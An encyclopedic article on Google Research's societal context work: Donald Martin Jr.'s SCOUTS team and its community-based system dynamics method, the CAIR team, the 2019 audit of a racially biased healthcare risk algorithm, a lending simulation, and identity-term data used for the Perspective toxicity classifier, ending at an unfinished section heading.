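# Societal context research at Google: Donald Martin Jr., SCOUTS and the Context in AI Research team

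## Two Google teams and the problem they began with, 2017 to 2026

In 2023, Societal Context Understanding Tools and Solutions (SCOUTS) and Context in AI Research (CAIR) were separate teams in Google Research, and both worked on machine learning. Donald Martin Jr., a technical program manager, led SCOUTS, which focused on societal context, meaning the social, cultural, historical, political and economic circumstances in which people build and use a product. In *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, Martin (2023) wrote that the team aimed to give developers structured knowledge of society that communities have validated, starting from the first discussion of a problem.

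Katherine Heller, a research scientist, presented CAIR in November 2023, four months after Martin's post. The "context" in the team's name refers to the whole process of making an AI system. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Heller, 2023) divides that process into data, model, deployment and human feedback. CAIR specialized in building models, starting in health and later expanding to other areas.

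The two teams had different people, but readers easily confuse them, especially because CAIR also worked with community groups and used diagrams of cause and effect. Heller's acknowledgements list 27 people, but not Martin. Martin credited two other Google Research teams and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, with helping SCOUTS develop its description of societal context, and did not mention CAIR. There is no sign that a later reorganization joined SCOUTS and CAIR, though there is little public information about either team after 2023.

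### The healthcare algorithm

Martin's main example of what goes wrong without societal context comes from outside Google. American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to help choose patients. In October 2019 *Science* published an audit of one widely used product, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

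The goal was to find the patients who would benefit most from the program. Benefit is hard to predict because it depends on how the same patient would fare with and without the extra help. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the task became predicting need. Insurance databases record spending but not need, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The inputs were age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the resulting score for enrollment and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

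Data scientists call this work problem formulation, the step in which they turn a broad goal into a quantity that a model can predict. Spending served here as a proxy variable, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The choice was defensible because sicker people cost more on average, the program existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted costs.

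Judged as a forecast of spending, the score treated both groups alike. The test that Obermeyer and colleagues applied is a form of calibration. If R is the risk score and Y the outcome of interest, an algorithm without this kind of bias satisfies

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black],

so that White and Black patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. With the following year's costs as Y, the two sides nearly matched: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as Y, they came apart. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same scores.

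The explanation is that Black patients did not get care they needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to earlier research on transport, on jobs and child care that compete with appointments, on discrimination by doctors, and on mistrust of medicine. Some studies trace that mistrust to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that correctly forecasts this spending will rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White patient, so making the forecast more accurate does not help.

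To measure the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm had to predict.

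A further experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the quantity each model predicted, and then looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Quantity the model predicted | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
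|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted illness was somewhat better at finding sick patients, though somewhat worse at finding expensive ones, and it nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. A hospital could have defended any of the three targets as a reasonable measure of who would benefit. Doctors had the patients' records and the final say in many cases, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among people with similar scores.

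After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the data, inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This test used stored data, and in 2019 they still hoped to put an improved version into a future release.

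### The problem understanding chasm

Martin believed the mistake occurred before anyone chose a column in a database. Product development starts with problem understanding, and what developers believe at that stage shapes how they formulate the problem, which data they choose and how they design the model. Developers who lack knowledge of societal context tend to leave it out. Their view of the problem is then shallow and quantitative, while the people who live with the problem have a deep, qualitative understanding of it. Martin called this gap the "problem understanding chasm".

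He applied the idea to the healthcare algorithm using the concept of a causal theory, which is a person's stated or unstated belief about what causes a problem. In his account, the designers believed that complex illness would raise spending in every population, so spending seemed like a natural proxy for need. Their theory left out poor access to care, distrust of the health system and underdiagnosis caused by human bias.

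Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025) make the same point in terms of epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, in *SYMBIOSIS*, a paper on software for exploring diagrams of social problems. Society produces the problems that developers want to solve and the data they train their models on, so a developer who ignores society may misread both. Their example is predictive policing. A model trained on past records leads police to send more officers to certain places, the officers make more arrests there, and those arrests feed back into the model as evidence of more crime, whatever the true crime rate.

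Martin called the chasm the root cause of the healthcare case, but the audit does not establish that. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until their analysis was complete, and they did not report what the designers had believed. The designers may have held the theory that Martin attributes to them, or they may simply have followed an industry that already measured success in dollars. Patients were also not the only people with the missing knowledge, since researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Academics found the repair by using medical records and a better target, without having to convene the affected patients.

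Still, the audit depended on unusual access to a product that health systems across the country were already using. Patients who avoid clinics or cannot reach them know why from experience, and a developer could ask them before writing any code. The healthcare algorithm illustrates this practical argument for Martin's approach but does not test it.

### Martin's route to the subject

Martin had settled on a method before the audit appeared. In an interview with Annie Jean-Baptiste, who was then responsible for promoting product inclusion at Google, he recalled joining the company's Trust and Safety organization in 2017 to help it understand the societal issues that affect its users. *Exploring System Dynamics, inclusive ML and societal impact* (Jean-Baptiste, 2019) records that he went to the first conference of Data for Black Lives, a group of activists, organizers and engineers, to meet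 people whose work combined data science, community organizing and social justice. It occurred to him there that they could use a method for analyzing the complex problems they faced.

He proposed system dynamics, which represents a problem through feedback loops, accumulations and delays. Yeshimabeit Milner, a co-founder of the group, let him organize a workshop at its second conference, in January 2019. The workshop taught community based system dynamics (CBSD), a variant in which the people affected build the models themselves. Martin was then a technical program manager in Trust and Safety's Global Product Policy group. He told Jean-Baptiste that the Black community's expertise on the problems it faces was as valuable for building AI products that benefit everyone as the technical skill of engineers who had never lived with those problems. The healthcare audit, which came out nine months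 after the workshop, gave him evidence for a view he already held.

By July 2023 Martin was running SCOUTS inside Google Research. He must have moved there from Trust and Safety in the previous four and a half years, but the exact date is unclear. His background was in management and engineering operations. His Data for Black Lives profile, *Donald Martin, Jr*, mentions executive-level technology posts and experience building IT and systems engineering organizations.

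### The teams' place inside Google

SCOUTS belonged to Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology (RAI-HCT), a part of Google Research. The organization's *Responsible AI* page lists work on fairness, safety, data practices and model interpretation, along with research that centers community knowledge. It is safe to infer that CAIR also belonged to RAI-HCT, although Heller did not name the organization in presenting the team. Heller's post carried the same "Responsible AI at Google Research" heading as posts from two RAI-HCT teams, and the organization's page features a study of documentation for health datasets that Heller counted among CAIR's projects.

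Google had reorganized its ethics and responsible AI teams after a public conflict. In 2020 it fired Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher. Months later it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics group with Gebru, and announced the restructuring. By September 2022 the teams reported to Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, who reported to Jeff Dean, the head of the research division (Kahn, 2022, *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*). Heller's acknowledgements a year later included both Gebru and Mitchell.

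Two sister teams worked on subjects close to Martin's and helped SCOUTS describe societal context. The Impact Lab examined the socioeconomic and human rights effects of AI. Smith-Loud (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, named six members and described a standing roundtable through which the lab consulted outside experts in education, law, social justice and economic development. Technology, AI, Society and Culture, a larger group, combined computer science with social science. Wilcox (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, wrote that the group regarded communities as experts in their own context, a view close to Martin's. Its work included tools for documenting datasets and methods for handling disagreement among the people who label data. SCOUTS differed from both teams in emphasizing causal theories and the use of system dynamics to draw them out.

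The reporting lines above these teams have changed. Google hired James Manyika in January 2022 as senior vice president of technology and society, reporting to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The responsible AI teams were then in Dean's reporting line, according to Kahn. By June 2026 Manyika's title was senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society, according to Nuwer (2026), in *James Manyika*, which suggests that he now oversees Google Research.

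Evidence about the teams is weaker after 2023. Martin's July 2023 post appears to be the last dated statement that he headed SCOUTS. *SYMBIOSIS*, from March 2025, uses the phrase "problem understanding chasm" and gives Google Research as the affiliation for him and his co-authors, but lists no team beside their names. A Data for Black Lives profile that was online in November 2025 listed him as head of SCOUTS, and a Google Research page that was online in January 2026 described SCOUTS in the present tense. Neither page has a date, so either could be years out of date. The same caution applies to *Dr. Jamila Smith-Loud*, a profile online in March 2026 that lists Smith-Loud as head of the Impact Lab, and to the RAI-HCT page, which was still online in August 2026.

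Company documents dated 2026 give little indication of whether the teams were still active. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February, opens with an overview of how the company governs AI, in which a review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models. The overview does not mention SCOUTS, CAIR or RAI-HCT, but a summary at that level could easily omit active research teams.

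## The 2020 method for describing societal context

Martin set out his method in two 2020 papers, written with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Andrew Smart of Google, William Isaac of DeepMind and Jill Kuhlberg of System Stars, an outside organization. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* proposed that the people a product will affect should help to formulate the problem. It was a six-page paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The longer paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, supplied the theory, in the form of a model of society, and a worked example that simulated a lending market.

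An "abstraction boundary" is the line between what designers represent and what they leave out. Most researchers studying fairness in machine learning drew that line around the model, its inputs and its outputs. Martin and colleagues wanted to extend it to the people who fund, build, use or are affected by a product. Other researchers had already called for attention to "social context", but they used several names for it and didn't clearly explain what it contained, so the paper starts by defining it.

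### Agents, precepts and artifacts

The definition treats society as a complex adaptive system, which has many parts that each adapt to their own surroundings, with no part seeing or controlling the whole. Ants, for example, build elaborate nests although no ant has the plan. Small changes in such a system can have large effects, which may take months or years to appear. The sociologist Walter Buckley described society in these terms in the 1960s.

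Martin and colleagues divided the contents of the system into three types:

- **Agents** process information and act. They include people, families and companies, but also thermostats and machine learning systems.
- **Precepts** are the internal rules and structures that drive and limit what agents do. In people they run from instincts to beliefs, values and stereotypes.
- **Artifacts** are what agents' behavior produces, such as roads, laws, data and software.

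Precepts shape behavior, behavior produces artifacts, and exposure to artifacts changes precepts. For example, court officials who believe judges are poor at predicting which defendants will miss their trials might buy software that scores defendants. The scores could then change how judges think about risk. The judges' decisions would become data for the next version of the software, so a designer who looks only at the data would see only one part of this loop.

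Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A company, for example, is both an agent and something that other agents made. Theorists had not agreed on a list of element types, so the team combined several earlier lists. The result is a way to organize questions, and no experiment could show it to be right or wrong. It mainly directs attention to precepts, which the paper describes as the most influential part of societal context and among the hardest to measure. Three years later, Martin still presented the idea that precepts matter most as a hypothesis.

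Four precepts matter most for a product. A perceived need may be physical, like food, or social, like safety or justice. Criminal justice agencies, for example, bought risk assessment products such as COMPAS to meet a perceived need for better pretrial decisions. A perceived problem is the gap a person sees between a need and how fully it is being met. A causal theory is that person's explanation of the gap. Goals and strategies usually follow from the explanation. A job seeker who blames the local economy may move to another city, while one who blames a lack of training may enroll in college.

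People can disagree at every stage. An agency buying risk scores and the family of someone in jail may see different problems in the same court and have different ideas of a fair outcome.

### Collaborative causal theory formation

Product managers and funders also rely on causal theories to decide whom a product is for and whether to use machine learning at all. They seldom write those theories down, so nobody can check them, and teams often decide based on whatever data they have. Martin and colleagues saw three further weaknesses in ordinary product development: the people in charge have backgrounds that are too similar, the process ignores how society reacts to a product, and the groups most exposed to harm are usually absent when a team first conceives the product.

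Martin and colleagues left the lack of variety to existing efforts to diversify the industry. For the other weaknesses, they proposed collaborative causal theory formation, which means drawing out the causal theories of everyone with a stake in the problem, comparing them and combining them into a fuller one. Ethnographers and other social scientists already had methods for collecting people's accounts, but Martin and colleagues thought those methods were poorly suited to feedback and delay, so they chose system dynamics.

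Jay Forrester developed system dynamics in the 1950s, after work on control systems and aircraft simulators. He traced puzzling swings in companies' inventories and orders to managers who had not allowed for the effects of their earlier decisions. Hovmand (2014), in *Introduction to Community-Based System Dynamics*, used a similar problem in commercial fishing as an example. When fish become scarce, revenue falls, so fishers expand their fleets to restore it. The larger fleets deplete the stock faster, and revenue falls again.

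Forrester later modeled the growth and decline of cities, and critics objected that the model contained his own assumptions and neglected those of city residents. Practitioners responded by building models in groups, mostly made up of managers in companies and governments. CBSD, the variant that Martin's 2019 workshop taught, extended the practice to the public. Hovmand's aim was partly political, since communities that understood a model could press for the changes it supported.

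### From a trend to a simulation

A CBSD project begins with participants drawing a graph of how something they care about has changed over time, where they want it to go and where they fear it will go. Practitioners call this graph the reference mode. In one Indian village, facilitators started from the declining supply of fuelwood. In a project on lending, the group would have to decide whether to graph credit scores or financial well-being, and whether rising scores are welcome if fewer people can borrow. Martin and colleagues thought this was the most important stage for affected people to take part in, because the choice of trend determines what the rest of the model is about.

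The group then draws a causal loop diagram. Each arrow represents a suspected causal link between two variables and carries a sign. A plus means the variables move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, which means it amplifies a change, while a loop with an odd number is balancing, which means it counteracts the change.

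The lending example has one of each. Higher average credit scores lead to more loans, more borrowers and more payments, and the payments raise scores further. Having more borrowers also leads to more defaults, which lower scores and restrict later lending. Two short strokes across an arrow mark a delay, such as the time before repayments improve a score. Participants should include every factor they think is relevant, even if nobody has data on it, because leaving a factor out amounts to assuming it has no effect. People can learn to draw these diagrams quickly. Martin reported in 2023 that community groups had started making them within two hours.

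A stock and flow diagram makes the same ideas precise enough to calculate. Stocks are quantities that accumulate, and flows fill or drain them. The number of current borrowers, O, is a stock. It grows as people receive loans, at rate r, and shrinks as they pay them off, at rate p, or default, at rate f:

O(t) = O(0) + ∫₀ᵗ [r(s) − p(s) − f(s)] ds.

The paper defines the rate of paying off as

p(t) = O(t) · x / y,

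where x is the probability that a borrower repays and y is the average length of a loan. With 1,000 borrowers, a repayment probability of 0.8 and ten-year loans, 80 people finish paying each year. The average credit score is a second stock with its own flows. Small clouds at the ends of the flows show where the model stops. People who default disappear into one of them and have no further effect, and a participant looking at the diagram could object to that.

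Next a computer calculates how the stocks change over time. Where measurements are missing, modelers can use participants' estimates and vary them to see whether the result depends on the exact values. The group compares the output with the trend it drew at the start, revises the diagram and repeats the process. In Hovmand's version the cycle ends when participants take ownership of the model. A community may stop at diagrams in its early projects and start simulating only after several projects have built up enough skill.

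### The lending simulation

Martin and colleagues imagined a lender that wants to increase its profits and make more credit available. A machine learning system suggests two policies. One halves the credit score needed for a loan, and the other gives longer loans to borrowers with lower scores. The simulation covers 20 years, with the new policy starting in year 10 and an average payment of $1,000 a month. Both policies increase profits by nearly the same amount.

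The authors then divided the population into two groups that differed only in their probability of repaying, 0.8 for Group A and 0.6 for Group B. Both started with an average credit score of 550. Under the lower threshold, Group A's average score rose and the gap between the groups widened. Under longer loans, both groups' scores rose and Group B gained more, but a gap remained. A lender who looked only at profits would have had no reason to prefer either policy.

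However, when the lender changed neither policy, the groups' scores followed almost exactly the same paths as under the lower threshold. The gap between the groups would have widened anyway, so in this model the lower threshold mostly failed to help Group B and did it little additional harm. Martin and colleagues noted how closely the curves matched, but still wrote that the policy appeared to disadvantage the group.

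They explained the advantage of longer loans by saying that the policy slows defaults and gives borrowers more time to build their scores through payments. A small calculation, offered here only as an illustration, shows how far that explanation goes. The paper gives no formula for defaults, so assume that they mirror repayments:

f(t) = O(t) · (1 − x) / y.

Suppose each group has 1,000 borrowers with ten-year loans and receives 100 new loans a year, which keeps the number of borrowers steady. The lender then doubles the length of all loans to 20 years and still makes 100 new loans a year to each group.

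| Point in time | Borrowers in each group | Group A defaults per year | Group B defaults per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Immediately after | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Ten years after | about 1,390 | about 14 | about 28 |
| In the long run | 2,000 | 20 | 40 |

Yearly defaults halve at first because borrowers leave the pool half as fast. The pool then grows, and yearly defaults climb back to their original level. Each borrower in Group B still has a 40% chance of defaulting eventually, so the longer loan delays defaults without preventing any. Scores could still improve, since borrowers make more payments before they leave and the yearly default rate per borrower stays at half its old level. A real lender might do better if smaller installments made repayment more likely, or worse if borrowers struggled with the extra interest. The simulation followed the new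 policy for only ten years. In this illustration, yearly defaults would by then have risen back by less than half of their initial fall.

### Causal graphs and informants

Martin and colleagues presented the ability to model feedback as the main advantage of system dynamics over the causal graphs that other fairness researchers used. Those graphs are usually acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. It seems impossible to draw a loop from credit scores to loans and back in an acyclic graph.

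A standard way around it is to give every variable a separate copy for each period. This year's score affects this year's loan, which affects next year's score, and no arrow has to point backward. In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) used such graphs to restate several published models of long-term unfairness. One was a lending model in which scores rise after repayment, fall after default and stay the same for people who receive no loan. They also described how a fixed threshold can move two groups in opposite directions if people above it receive something that improves their position and people below it become worse off.

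Acyclic graphs can therefore express feedback, and the two notations differ mainly in convenience. A causal loop diagram shows in one circle what an acyclic graph spreads over many copies of the same variables, which helps beginners. A practical advantage of causal graphs is that, under suitable assumptions, researchers can use them to estimate a new policy's effects from records collected under an old one. The lending simulation used no records. Creager and colleagues also thought that graphs could help people without technical training question a model's assumptions, so this openness is not unique to system dynamics.

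The stronger argument for community based system dynamics (CBSD) is that participants help build the model. In an ordinary consultation, researchers interview people about a problem that someone else has defined, then build the model themselves. CBSD teaches participants to build and question models, with the aim that they can eventually do so on their own. Hovmand considered a project a failure if participants were no more involved at the end than at the start.

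He also warned of a "sleight of hand", in which a community draws a diagram, policymakers act on a simulation only loosely related to it, and everyone believes that the community shaped the decision. The risk is greatest when someone converts the loop diagram into equations, and Martin and colleagues acknowledged that the two need not match variable for variable. Participants who understand only the diagram cannot tell whether the equations still express their theory.

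Language models have made this concern more pressing because they can now do part of the drawing. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's models turn written descriptions into causal links. The o1 model scored 100%, while GPT-4o found every link but had trouble assigning plus signs when the text described two things falling together. The paper also warns that easier modeling could leave fewer people engaged in systems thinking. A company could produce a plausible diagram of a community's problem without meeting anyone from the community, and would lose the learning that CBSD is meant to provide.

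### Objections and open problems

The lending model shows what follows from a set of assumptions, and the researchers made up its numbers. They called it a simplified illustration but also claimed that its lessons about taking a wider view "hold in general", which one invented example cannot establish. The model also did not demonstrate participation, since the researchers chose the variables and starting values themselves.

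Its treatment of repayment is a more serious weakness. The two groups have identical rules and differ only in one number, which accounts for the whole difference in their outcomes. According to the paper, this number represents all the unobserved influences on repayment, such as income and education, but those are the social circumstances the method is supposed to bring into the model. A community group might well have started by asking why one group repays less often, and its answer could have suggested a remedy other than longer loans.

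Participation also cannot guarantee a correct theory. Martin and colleagues held that everyone's view of a complex problem is incomplete, and this applies to communities as well as engineers. Combining incomplete views may fill gaps, but it may also produce a wrong diagram that everyone accepts. An arrow in the diagram can be based on anything from a guess to rigorous research. Simulation can show that a theory fails to produce the trend it was meant to explain, but many theories could produce the same trend, so evidence from outside the workshop is still necessary.

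In the workshop paper, Martin and colleagues made a bolder claim about the healthcare algorithm, writing that equitable participation by African Americans with experience of the health system would "likely" have averted the biased outcome. Nobody has tested this, and the audit found the bias without a workshop. The audit does give the argument some support, because someone had to know to check health, and Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that creating better targets takes deep understanding of the subject. But their understanding came from medicine and economics, so it is unclear how much a community workshop would have added.

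The 2020 papers cited CBSD's use in maternal health, food supply, mental health and alcohol abuse as evidence that it works. A later review of its use in preventing health and social problems found limited measurement of success. Felmingham, Backholer and colleagues (2023), in *Success of community-based system dynamics in prevention interventions*, identified 34 articles, of which 16 used a specific tool to measure success, most often interviews or surveys. The others relied on their authors' observations. One article reported a randomized trial of an Australian program against childhood obesity. According to *Four-Year Behavioral, Health-Related Quality of Life, and BMI Outcomes* (2021), researchers randomly assigned ten communities to begin the program in 2015 or four years later. The Victorian Department of Health's *Mobilising communities to tackle childhood obesity* credits the program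 with improvements in children's takeaway food intake and quality of life. That is encouraging for community action, but the trial tested a whole program of local measures, so it provides little evidence about whether loop diagrams lead to better software.

Martin and colleagues listed several unsolved problems. They did not know how a company with customers worldwide could repeat such intensive local work, or how it would manage the large amount of qualitative knowledge the work produced. They also left open how to represent race and gender. Critics of causal models had argued that each is a complex system in itself, which a single variable cannot capture. The lending example does not address this question because it defines its groups only by a repayment probability.

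They also worried that a detailed model of how a marginalized community comes to harm could help someone exploit that community. They proposed working with community members as partners instead of mining them for information. Partnership gives a community more say over what goes into a model, but the community would also need control over who can see the finished version, and the paper proposes no rules for that.

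## Using the method with communities, classifiers and simulations, 2019 to 2025

Unlike the lending simulation in the 2020 papers, a project with Data for Black Lives involved community members. In November 2018 Martin's team held a "learning lab" in system dynamics for about 15 people, including Google employees, to prepare the teachers of a planned workshop. Community organizers had advised that these teachers should share the experiences of the people attending. Two months later more than 400 people came to the Data for Black Lives conference at MIT, with Google as lead sponsor, and 70 of them joined the workshop. Ten community facilitators led small groups through the causes of the racial wealth gap in the United States.

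Some of them continued by video. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020), which Martin co-authored, describes four monthly calls about medical algorithms between September 2019 and January 2020. Eight people took part besides the three organizers. Two to six of them joined each call, and only one joined all four. The eight worked in public health, education, environmental justice, youth development, government and technology. The organizers did not collect information on participants' race.

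The organizers began with a graph of how accurately an algorithm detects an illness. On the first call, the participants replaced it with a graph of the share of sick people who get effective treatment, since accuracy matters only if it helps patients. They also pointed out that a missed illness and a false alarm may do different kinds of harm, so the organizers rebuilt part of the model to separate the two.

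### Trust, screening and data

In the model, a reinforcing loop explains why diagnostic data lack Black patients. People who trust medical care are more likely to go for screening, which produces samples for training an algorithm. A better-trained algorithm misses fewer cases, so fewer patients die of treatable illnesses and trust rises. The same loop can hold back a group with low trust, because fewer of its members go for screening, developers get less data and the algorithm stays worse for that group. A balancing loop limits the gains, because screening more people with a poor algorithm also produces more missed cases, and the resulting deaths reduce trust.

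Trust in the model depends partly on memory. One stock holds memories of successful treatment and another holds memories of deaths that people blame on medical care. Participants said that bad experiences stay with people longer, so the organizers made deaths take ten years to forget and successes five. If treatment succeeds for 80 people every year and 20 die, the stocks settle at about 80 × 5 = 400 good memories and 20 × 10 = 200 bad ones. Good memories then make up 67% of the total, although 80% of the outcomes were good. In the model, Black Americans also start with lower trust and more remembered deaths, to reflect the Tuskegee study and other abuses.

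The organizers simulated 20 years and introduced each policy in year 5. Raising the screening rate by 15% increased the fraction of Black Americans treated by only about 2%, because neither the algorithm nor access to treatment had improved. A publicity campaign that made people remember good experiences for eight years instead of five increased treatment about as much over the 20 years and raised trust much more. After another 20 years, it had increased treatment by 5%. In the small example above, the campaign would raise the share of good memories from 67% to 76% without anyone receiving better care.

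The simulation's most useful result is that an algorithm appeared to work better for Black patients than for White patients when it actually worked worse. This can happen because developers learn of a missed case only when the patient comes back and another test finds the illness. In an invented example, an algorithm catches 80 of 100 sick White patients and 70 of 100 sick Black patients. If 16 of the 20 missed White patients return and are diagnosed, the developers see 80 successes in 96 known cases, or 83%. If only 6 of the 30 missed Black patients return and are diagnosed, they see 70 in 76, or 92%.

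That affected the last policy, in which developers kept collecting training data until the algorithm seemed good enough. Treatment rates improved, but by less when developers judged the algorithm separately for each group. This is a standard fairness check, but here it misled developers into stopping data collection from Black patients too soon.

A developer could test this explanation with real follow-up records. The size of the simulated effects is less certain, because the organizers modeled a generic illness and had no historical trend to check the simulation against. Kuhlberg and colleagues acknowledged that the results depend on how a modeler represents trust, and they doubted that real developers monitor and retrain their algorithms as the model assumes. They reported no change to any product.

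### Criticism of company-run participation

Two papers from 2022 questioned what participants gain from projects like this. In one of them, *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned of "participation washing", in which an organization involves people to make a decision look legitimate. They distinguished unpaid or poorly paid work on data, short consultations, and long-term partnerships that aim at justice. Their examples of participation as work included Google's use of contractors to collect selfies from members of minority groups for nominal rewards. They named Data for Black Lives as an example of activism for justice, but doubted that long-term partnerships with that aim could survive inside companies, which need products that scale cheaply across many settings.

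In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac, Prabhakaran and colleagues focused on power in participation. They noted that American companies in the 1970s and 1980s brought users into the design of office technology to improve products and cut costs, whether or not the users benefited. They also cited Sherry Arnstein's 1969 argument that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim to have considered everyone while only some people gain. The criticism came partly from Martin's own collaborators, since Isaac and Prabhakaran had co-written the 2020 papers with him. Birhane and colleagues still wanted participation to grow, but with clearer standards for who should benefit.

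Martin called SCOUTS' methods "non-extractive" because community-based system dynamics teaches people to model their problems "directly without intermediaries". Participants keep that skill and can use it for purposes unrelated to Google.

The calls only partly matched that description. Participants changed the central question and influenced how trust was handled, but the three organizers chose the equations and starting values in separate meetings. Martin had also told Jean-Baptiste in 2019 that communities' models could give product managers and user researchers data about people's needs, which is a benefit to the company. The participants had moved the discussion away from the algorithm and toward treatment, but Martin's 2023 account presented the diagram as a theory of the data gap, with trust as the way to get more screening and therefore more data.

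They also had no say over a product, because the project did not involve one. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 participatory AI projects and required each to have both an AI system and a documented way for affected people to influence decisions about it. The Data for Black Lives calls would probably not meet the first requirement. People in the mapped projects participated most often in problem formulation, evaluation and governance, and less often in model development or training. Martin's focus on problem formulation is therefore fairly common among these projects, although his use of causal modeling is distinctive.

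There are some signs of interest outside Google. Lam, in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, cites Martin's work and uses causal loop diagrams to explain how gaps between groups persist. Lam derived the diagrams from general principles and political theory, so the paper uses the method's notation without its community participation. McMaster University Library's *Applying community-based system dynamics to combat AI bias* recommends a talk by Martin to learners. Neither is an example of another developer using the method to build a product.

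### Identity terms and the Perspective classifier

The clearest case of SCOUTS's work reaching a product was Perspective, a widely used classifier that scores how toxic a comment is, run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies. Croak (2023), the head of responsible AI research, reported in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* that an experimental "societal context repository" had supplied the Perspective team with data on terms for ethnicity, religion, age, gender and sexual orientation in several languages. The data covered the identity a term refers to and its connotation, the attitude it carries beyond its literal sense. Jigsaw used this information to prepare data and evaluate models.

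Such data address a known source of false alarms. People who write abuse often name the group they are attacking, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. It may then score "I am a lesbian" as more toxic than "I am a man". Suppose 600 of the 1,000 comments containing an identity term in a training set are toxic, compared with 10% of comments overall. Adding 5,000 harmless comments that contain the term would lower its rate to 600 in 6,000, also 10%, and make the classifier less likely to react to the word alone.

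A developer needs a good list of terms to do this. Simple word matching misses unfamiliar names for a group and counts "black" as a reference to race even when it means the color. Connotation helps separate neutral names from slurs, which may be valid signals for a classifier.

Croak wrote that the repository's data could "significantly reduce unintended biases" and that Jigsaw had applied the data to Perspective, but gave no figure. Without error rates for each group before and after the change, the size of any improvement is unknown. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026, because newer AI has reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool. After that, outsiders will no longer be able to test the live classifier.

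More detailed results exist for TIDAL, a similar but apparently separate resource. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) introduced this English lexicon of terms for race, nationality, religion, sexual orientation and gender. The paper gives a count of 15,123 terms, while an abstract on Google Research's *Emmanuel Klu* page gives 15,135. Each entry can record a group, a neutral or pejorative connotation and whether the term has other meanings. The starting terms came from United Nations population tables, a coding scheme for political events, two LGBTQ glossaries and Wikipedia. *TIDE* does not list the societal context repository among its sources, and Martin was not an author.

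In one test, annotators marked identity terms in 337 online comments. With suggestions from the lexicon, they took 45.5 seconds per judgment instead of 82.5, and a standard measure of their agreement rose by 89%. Some of that rise may have happened only because annotators accepted the same suggestions. In another test, on 298 comments, showing annotators the group and connotation of each term raised their agreement about toxicity by 14%.

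The debiasing tests had mixed results:

- **Stability.** Klu and Sethi trained classifiers to give the same answer when someone removes an identity term from a comment. By their definition, the rate of changed answers was 0.37 percentage points above the original classifier's with an older keyword list and 0.08 points above it with TIDAL. TIDAL was better than the keyword list, but neither version improved on the original overall. For terms about homosexuality, both did.
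- **Balanced training data.** Using TIDAL to find harmless Wikipedia snippets to add to the training data made a classifier's performance more equal across groups but lowered its overall performance. Generating new versions of examples with different identity terms gave the best overall performance and the most equal results, on a test made of artificial sentences.

These results show that a richer lexicon can help, depending on how a developer uses it, but they cannot replace the missing Perspective figures. TIDAL also falls short of the community validation Martin wanted, because paid contributors researched the terms in dictionaries and other public sources. Klu and Sethi recognized this and suggested that future projects let the groups concerned govern how others describe them and use their data.

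### SDGym

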